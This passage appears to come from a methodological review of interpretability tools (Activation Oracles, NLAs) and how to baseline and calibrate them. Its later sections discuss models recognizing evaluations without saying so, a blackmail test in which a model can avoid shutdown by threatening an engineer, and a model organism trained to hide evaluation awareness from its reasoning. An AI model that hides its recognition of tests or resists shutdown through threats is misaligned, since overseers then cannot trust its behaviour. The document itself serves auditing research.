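Scores also depend on the prompts given to the target. In a small test to compare layers, Torrielli and colleagues used five target prompts. Their full test used 100 target prompts and three questions for the oracle. Three oracles used the same layer in both tests, and each scored 6 to 12 points higher in the small one. The small test had only 100 samples per oracle, so no single difference is conclusive, but all three are in the same direction. A 10-point lead on one set of prompts could easily disappear on another.

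An experimenter should write several questions before seeing any test results and report each method's average and range across them. To compare the methods at their best, the experimenter should give each one the same number of candidate prompts and use validation data to choose among them. Bauer and colleagues found that AUC varied less with wording than accuracy did, which is another reason to prefer AUC for yes/no questions.

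When Li and colleagues reran Patchscopes, they found that scores can change even when the prompts don't. Torrielli and colleagues found that one software implementation of attention noticeably changed the activations of Qwen3.6-27B on a prompt of about 170 tokens, although the model's text output stayed the same. Repeating part of the experiment and checking a few stored activations against a second implementation would have revealed the problem.

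### Sampling the answer several times

An oracle that is guessing may change its answer each time, so agreement between samples can help identify reliable answers. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per item on the Taboo task and kept an item only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Without the filter, 46.6% of answers were correct. The filter kept 19.4% of items, and 94.3% of those were correct.

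Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would answer about 466 correctly without the filter. With it, the auditor would see 194 answers, about 183 of them correct and 11 wrong. The filter removes nearly all the errors, but also about 60% of the correct answers. This is useful for an auditor who has to investigate every claim, but not if each model hides a single secret and the filter returns nothing for most models.

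The same filter should apply to the baseline. Comparing the oracle's 94.3% with the accuracy of a text-only model that has to answer every item would mostly measure the effect of leaving out difficult items. A fair comparison would sample both methods ten times and compare their accuracy on the same share of items, such as each method's most consistent 20%.

Agreement also doesn't show where an answer came from. LIT might have repeated the same stereotyped country for a PersonaQA name in every sample, and the filter would have kept it. Running the filter without activations, or with activations from another target, would show how often the verbalizer's samples agree for reasons unrelated to the target's activations.

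Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a related check for NLAs. They looked at whether a claim recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and found that recurring claims were more often true. They tested this only on claims about the input text, so it may not hold for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

### Whether the stated confidence means anything

The share of samples that agree looks like a probability, but 80% agreement need not mean that the answer is right 80% of the time. A confidence score that does have this property is called calibrated. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways of getting a confidence score from an oracle, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle. They measured calibration by sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence and computing the expected calibration error (ECE):

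$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. A score of 0 is perfect, but an oracle that is right 41% of the time would score 0 if it reported 41% confidence in every answer, which would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. They therefore also computed an AUC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

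| Source of the confidence score | ECE across the four oracles | AUC across the four oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen word among the 20 candidates | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 samples (temperature 1) | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the word in a free-text answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
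| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The oracles' written confidence scores are useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question but reading the probabilities of five fixed labels recovered some of the signal. As in the sycophancy test, the logits contained information that was missing from the written answer.

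Torrielli and colleagues recommend agreement among samples for an auditor who has neither a list of candidates nor labelled examples, because its worst ECE was lower than that of the other free-text methods. Ten samples gave most of the benefit of 20. The best sampling temperature, which controls how much the answers vary, differed between oracles, but five labelled secret words were enough to choose a good one.

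Labels can also correct a badly calibrated score. When Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction on a random half of the samples, almost every method had an ECE near 0 on the other half, even the written number. But both halves contained the same 20 words. On Qwen3-8B, when they fitted the correction on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the written number still had an ECE of about 0.22. Three of the four corrections raised the ECE of agreement among samples from 0.06 to 0.09. If calibration doesn't fully carry over from one secret word to another, an auditor shouldn't expect it to carry over to a hidden objective.

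### Testing the difference

Two methods that answer the same items should be compared item by item, for example with McNemar's test, which uses only the items where one method is right and the other is wrong. Suppose a verbalizer leads a text-only model by 10 points on 100 items. If the verbalizer alone is right on 15 items and the text-only model alone is right on 5, the exact test gives $p = 0.04$. If the counts are 30 and 20, the lead is the same but $p = 0.20$. The accuracy scores can be identical in both cases, so a report should include both counts.

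Testing on many tasks makes a false positive more likely. Li and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For six tasks, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.008, so the first result above is no longer significant.

McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. The 6,000 samples of Torrielli and colleagues came from only 20 target models per oracle, and accuracy varied by a factor of ten between secret words. They repeated the analysis by resampling whole words, each with all 300 of its samples. The main differences between confidence methods appeared in almost every resample. A comparison with a baseline needs the same check, because two or three easy words could account for a verbalizer's lead.

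### Checklist

- **Data:** Give the text-only model everything the target had read and written up to the last activation. Give probes and SAE lookups the same layers and positions as the verbalizer. If the verbalizer trained on the task, train the baselines on the same labels, and keep related items out of the test set.
- **Tuning:** Allow every method the same number of trial prompts and settings. Choose layers, windows, prompts and cut-offs on validation data, and report how many options were tried.
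- **Attempts:** Fix the number of guesses and the rule for combining them. If one method gets a candidate list or an agreement filter, give it to all of them.
- **Scoring:** Use the AUC for yes/no questions and the same answer length and extraction rule for free text. Hide from the grader which method produced an answer.
- **Compute:** Report training cost separately from the cost per answer. For example, 50 NLA descriptions take about 25,000 tokens. Try a text-only model that can spend as many on reasoning or repeated answers.
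- **Significance:** Compare methods on the same items with a paired test and correct for the number of tasks. For AUCs, resample items and recompute the difference each time. When many items share a target model, resample whole models.

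## Judging published results that omit a baseline

A paper can omit a baseline and still support its main claim, because different claims need different comparisons. To show that more varied training data improves a verbalizer, researchers have to compare a version trained on that data with one trained on narrower data. That comparison can't show that the verbalizer reveals anything hidden, since both versions may be reconstructing the input text.

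A reader can start by writing down the claim, then sorting the methods in the results into versions of the verbalizer and methods that work without one. A figure with four bars may show only versions of the verbalizer and no rival method. The reader can also try to answer an example item from the paper using only the item's text. If that is easy, a high score is little evidence about the target model's hidden knowledge, and a baseline that scores near chance is probably not working.

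### Classification and hallucination detection with Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven yes/no datasets left out of training. The questions included whether a text was in a given language, whether a sentence was about one person or several, and whether a headline was about Donald Trump. The oracle received a single activation from near the end of each text. Each dataset had 250 examples, and the researchers asked about each example in three different wordings.

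Oracles trained on the full mixture outperformed both an untrained model and oracles trained only on questions about system prompts, but these are all versions of the verbalizer. Neither the main text nor the appendices on these datasets compare the oracles with a linear probe or a model that reads the text.

The untrained model scored near chance, which Karvonen and colleagues think reflects its sensitivity to the prompt format. They acknowledge that the second comparison is also easy to win, because the system-prompt questions include no classification tasks.

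Both missing baselines would probably have been strong. A search for the word "Trump" would correctly classify one of the example headlines, "House G.O.P. Signals Break With Trump Over Tariff Threat". Four of the seven datasets come from a study of probing, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), so labels suitable for training probes already existed.

The result still supports Karvonen and colleagues' claim that oracles can answer kinds of yes/no questions they weren't trained on. It doesn't show that an oracle is a good classifier compared with other methods, or that it found any information that wasn't in the text. Because the oracle had no labels for these datasets, the most useful comparison would be with probes trained on 5, 10, 50 and more labelled examples. The number of examples a probe needs to match the oracle would show how much labelling the oracle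 saves.

Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple baseline for hallucination detection, asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own statements, and reported the result although it didn't favour their method. They first asked Qwen3-8B for specific details about the film *Her* and found three errors among the 14 details in its answer. They then gave the oracle activations from individual tokens and asked it whether the model was confident that the statement was accurate. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. The follow-up questions worked about as well.

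One answer is too little evidence to rank the methods. Flagging three of the 14 details at random would catch at least two of the errors about 9% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues call the experiment anecdotal and did not pursue it. The experiment still shows that anyone who proposes a verbalizer for detecting hallucinations should first try asking the model.

### The five quantitative evaluations of NLAs

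Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to test whether NLA descriptions become more informative during training. The tasks have known answers, which a grader tries to work out from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. For example, the classification score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

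The main limitation of the NLA evaluations, as the paper acknowledges, is that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five tasks. The paper therefore uses the scores only to compare NLAs with one another, especially at different points in the same training run. For that purpose, an earlier version of the NLA is the right baseline, and the evaluations don't need a text-only model.

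The scores can't show how good the descriptions are in absolute terms. If a model that reads the whole input would score 87% on classification, the trained NLA has almost no room to improve. If it would score 99%, the descriptions are missing a good deal of information. A probe on the same activations could help explain why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the information may be absent from the chosen activation, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words. If a probe reached 98%, the information would be present in the activation, and the problem would lie in the descriptions or their grading.

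The first stage of training, on summaries of text, was enough to reach 83% on classification. Reinforcement learning, the distinctive part of the method, added three points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did include a strong, simpler baseline when they used NLAs for another purpose, answering questions. They fine-tuned NLA verbalizers for this task and compared them with models first trained only to reproduce the text before an activation. The simpler models were often as good and took less compute to train. They concluded that starting from an NLA is not currently the most practical way to build a question-answering oracle.

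### Evaluation awareness that the model does not mention

The most important NLA result reported without a baseline concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description out of 50 was flagged. By this rule, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested.

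Their noise floor was the 4% rate on 50 ordinary coding transcripts. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

The larger problem is that evaluations often look like evaluations, so the verbalizer might recognize the test itself. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, some descriptions named the evaluation. The missing baseline is a text-only model that reads each transcript up to the same 50 tokens.

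Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already had a suitable prompt for this baseline. To prepare the NLA's first training stage, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read partial texts and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" where each text stopped. Opus 4.6 could describe the transcripts with the same prompt, and the existing grader could score the descriptions in the same way. If these descriptions indicated a test as often as the NLA's did, the rates alone would be no evidence of what Claude had recognized.

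In place of a rival method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the NLA's rate moved when they changed something that should affect Claude's belief:

| Change | Result | Could a text-only model show the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts instead of ordinary use | Higher on many evaluations | Yes, the texts differ |
| More realistic prompts | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, some differences within noise | Yes, the prompts differ |
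| Adding or subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness | Rose or fell as predicted on all six evaluations | Less likely, the prompts stay the same |

For the second change, another Claude model judged the prompts and often rated the rewritten versions as more realistic. A model that only reads text can therefore detect at least some of the same difference.

The third test is the most informative. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness puts the concept into the activations, so an NLA that reports it has only detected what the researchers inserted. But subtracting the vector made the NLA mention evaluation awareness less often, which suggests the original mentions depended on information already in the activations. This result doesn't show whether that information was Claude's belief about its situation or a representation of test-like text.

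### Asking the model instead

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the answer to a follow-up question, such as whether the preceding transcript comes from an evaluation, might also track the model's belief, but they give two reasons for preferring the NLA.

One reason is that a follow-up question lets Claude draw new inferences from the whole transcript, and it might combine clues that it had not combined when it wrote its response. The NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation, so they speculate that it is less able to do this.

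The distinction is sound, and later work supports it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* points out that a separate question can't show whether the model recognized the test during the original interaction. But a single activation may carry enough of the scenario for a capable verbalizer to make its own inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede in their discussion that the verbalizer could infer more than the activation encodes. So their first reason shows a weakness of the separate question, but not that the NLA avoids it.

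The other reason is that a deceptive model could deny having recognized a test, whereas training rewards the verbalizer for describing everything in the activation. This matters for future audits, but there is evidence that asking works to some extent for Opus 4.6. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluation contexts when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions had meanwhile fallen from 11.0% to 2.3%.

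Even if the NLA's descriptions are accurate, they are less complete than the argument requires. In the blackmail evaluation, where Claude can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than Claude stated it openly. This was partly because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right next to Claude's statement didn't mention a test.

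Neither reason applies to a linear probe, which reads the activation directly and has almost no capacity for further inference. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that probes may meet both requirements. They already had most of a probe in their vector for evaluation awareness, which they calculated by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt that mentioned testing. Taking the dot product of each activation with this vector would have given a probe score without further training.

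### Later tests of probes and oracles

Other researchers have since trained such probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated evaluation from deployment prompts in every model tested, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. It used a random probe as a control, to check whether any direction in the activations would do as well. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a carefully designed probe for QwQ-32B, with 280 training items and 120 held-out ones. "Testing" is the first answer option in half of each class's items, so the probe can't succeed just by learning the answer letter.

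The labels in these datasets record whether a text is an evaluation, not whether the model recognized it as one. A random probe can't rule out that ordinary differences in wording explain the separation. A word-count classifier would test for this.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* was designed to provide better labels. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, while keeping any such recognition out of its written reasoning. They then tested whether methods built on the original model could predict the symbol from earlier activations. These are the AUCs for the best version of each method, at the point just before the model starts reasoning:

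| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes more likely, using an average of how the later layers transform activations. No method was reliable on all four sets. The oracle had the lowest median but did best on EvalAwareBench, so the medians don't establish a general ranking. The researchers chose the best option for each method, from 10 probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts, which makes all three medians somewhat too high.

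With the same readout as the oracle, the original model without oracle training had a median AUC of 0.36. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also let it use the best of the 18 readouts, which raised its median AUC to 0.58 and cut the apparent benefit of oracle training from 0.27 to 0.05.

They also found that BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.97, better than any method in the table. The main comparison omits a baseline in which a language model reads the whole prompt and judges whether it looks like a test.

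The study didn't include NLAs, so it doesn't show how they would have done. Its label also covers only some kinds of awareness. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, the model produced it on 99.7% of questions from the knowledge test MMLU but on only 5% of harmful requests from HarmBench. The model mostly reacted to the format of exam questions, whereas an auditor may care more about its reaction to a staged dilemma such as the blackmail scenario.

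### Earlier verbalizers

The original papers on verbalizers included some of the right comparisons. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with linear probes for feature extraction, and Pan and colleagues used probing baselines for LatentQA. Chen and colleagues built a no-activation comparison into SelfIE. Li and colleagues later added a text-only comparison for feature extraction.

These baselines test different things. A verbalizer that beats probes reads out more than a linear classifier trained on that data, but the extra accuracy may come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. SelfIE's comparison can show that the activation produced the word "Everest", but it can't show that the word was missing from the input.

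For LatentQA's questions about system prompts, the right text-only baseline depends on where the activations come from. If they come from the system prompt, the baseline is a model that reads that prompt, and it should be able to answer the questions. If they come from the later conversation, the baseline model should read only that conversation. A verbalizer that beats this second baseline has found information that wasn't evident from the conversation, although it may have done so by recovering the hidden prompt from the activations.

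Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, built two related tools. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues trained a model to describe a target model's beliefs about its user. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues compressed the target model's activations into a short list of concepts and had another model answer questions from that list.

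Karvonen and colleagues object that tests of earlier decoders, including LatentQA and the user-modelling tool, stayed close to the training tasks and, in particular, lacked practical problems where other methods could compete. For user modelling, a strong competitor would be a language model that reads the same conversation and guesses the user's age or occupation. If the conversation makes the user's occupation obvious, a correct answer from the tool reveals little about the target model. For the concept decoder, another useful control would be to give an ordinary language model the same concept list and question. If the two did equally well, that would suggest that the list itself is informative and that the trained decoder adds little.

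### Activation differences

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes the fullest comparison of the papers in this section. It tested whether an NLA can identify what fine-tuning changed in a model by reading the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned versions. The targets were three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice. The researchers reran the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), trained a new Activation Oracle for this model, and included a black-box agent. A grader scored each method's hypotheses from 1 to 5, averaged over five runs:

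| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation Oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous extreme-sports tips | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA clearly beat the black-box agent but had a lower mean score than either white-box method. Its descriptions tended to begin with a text's genre and format, and the agent reading them often missed the mention of finance or medicine. A better summary of the same descriptions might therefore raise the NLA's score.

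The black-box agent could send only five prompts to the two models, which makes it a weak version of the baseline by the standards of AuditBench. The result supports using activation differences when an auditor can send only a few prompts.

The paper's experiment on Taboo models has good controls but doesn't compare the NLA with any other method. The NLA often named the secret word from the tokens before the user's message. These tokens are the same for every prompt, so the word can't have come from the prompt. The second control was a comparison with models that hid other words. But the logit lens might have found the secret words in the same activation differences, and asking the models for a hint might have revealed them too.

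The paper also tested whether NLAs can interpret sums and differences of activations, as in "king − man + woman = queen". At the position of the word itself, the descriptions named the expected answer 80% to 87% of the time. The rate was still 77% to 82% on items where the activation of the third word ("woman" in this example) never produced the answer by itself, so simple word association is an unlikely explanation. A baseline that takes little compute would be to compare the combined vector with the activations of all 905 words in the dataset and pick the closest.

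### Unspoken reasoning and knowledge

Mathematics problems can be an ambiguous test of whether a verbalizer reveals reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Suppose a model has to give the sum of the first 20 odd numbers immediately, and the verbalizer mentions "n squared" and "400". The model may have used that formula, but the verbalizer may instead have recovered the question and solved it, or recovered both the question and the answer and supplied a likely method.

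A fair baseline gives another model the problem and the target model's answer, then asks it to guess the intermediate steps. Wrong answers make a better test than right ones because there are many ways to go wrong, though some mistakes are easy to guess from the answer. If experimenters correct the model by editing the description of a mistake, they should also try edits from unrelated problems, since almost any disturbance might change an answer the model is unsure of.

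These problems also affect the tests by Bazzani and Mossing. One checks whether an NLA description mentions a plausible technique for a mathematics problem, but a model could often infer such a technique from the problem itself. Other tests cover knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked. In one of these, the target reads English essays, each by a native speaker of one of nine languages, and the NLA description should reveal the writer's native language.

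The claim that the model won't state the answer needs its own baseline, which is asking the model in several ways. Uniform guessing would be right 11% of the time. A classifier trained on word counts from other essays would show how well the text alone predicts the language, and a probe would show whether the activation encodes the language linearly.

### The results side by side

| Result | Comparisons made | Most important one missing | What still follows |
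|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles on seven held-out classification datasets | Untrained model, narrower oracles | Text-only model, linear probe | Oracles can answer new kinds of yes/no questions |
| Activation Oracle on hallucinations | Follow-up questions to the model | More than one test answer | No advantage shown over asking |
| Five NLA evaluations | Other NLAs and earlier training stages | Text-only model, linear probe | Descriptions become more informative with training |
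| NLA-measured evaluation awareness | Verbalized awareness, ordinary use, changed prompts and activations | Text-only model at the same tokens, linear probe | The NLA responds to information related to evaluation |
| Patchscopes and LatentQA on feature extraction | Linear probes | Text-only model, supplied later | Verbalizers can extract more than some probes |
| NLA on models trained to give harmful advice | ADL, Activation Oracle, black-box agent | Stronger black-box agent | Differences help when questions are limited |
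| NLA on differences in Taboo models | Models with other secret words | Logit lens, requests for hints | Differences often contain the secret word |

### Whether generating hypotheses excuses a missing baseline

Defenders of NLAs can object that these comparisons test the wrong use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that auditors often begin with only a vague idea of why a model did something, so they can't yet pose a precise question or train a probe. An NLA may produce an explanation for the auditor to check by other means. It could be useful even if most of its explanations were wrong and a probe outperformed it on every known property.

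The researchers' best example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Across five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

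The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, and they later found such data. This lead was useful whether or not the NLA could beat a probe, and the confirmation didn't depend on the NLA.

But the example doesn't show that an NLA was needed. The behaviour already suggests looking for training examples with an English prompt and a foreign-language answer, and a language-identification program could find them quickly. An SAE feature for Russian might also have activated early in the prompt. Omitting a baseline matters here too, but the baseline should measure how many good leads an auditor would have had without the NLA.

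Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than the answer to a leading question. They have a point, because a question about Russian can hint at the answer. But NLA descriptions are long, and an auditor who reads hundreds of them will find some that fit almost any theory. Counting mentions of other languages was a good safeguard against this. When testing other hypotheses, auditors should also choose alternatives in advance and count mentions of those.

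A direct test would use incidents whose causes the experimenters know but the investigators don't. Some investigators would get an NLA, while others would spend the same amount of time and compute on transcripts, SAE features and searches of the training data. Everyone would rank their hypotheses before checking them, and the experimenters would count the correct ones and measure the time lost on false leads.

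The auditing game with the reward-model bias comes closest to this, and the NLA helped agents in it when they had no training data. But the game covers only one target model, and the cause of that model's behaviour was planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested predictions about ordinary behaviour and found no gain from an NLA.

A comparison should also include which hypotheses are correct, not just how many. Suppose an NLA produces ten hypotheses about a set of incidents, two of them correct, while a text-only model also produces ten, four of them correct. The text-only model is more accurate, but the NLA is still worth running if the text-only model missed its two correct hypotheses and checking the eight false ones doesn't take too much work. If the text-only model also found those two, running the NLA only added work.
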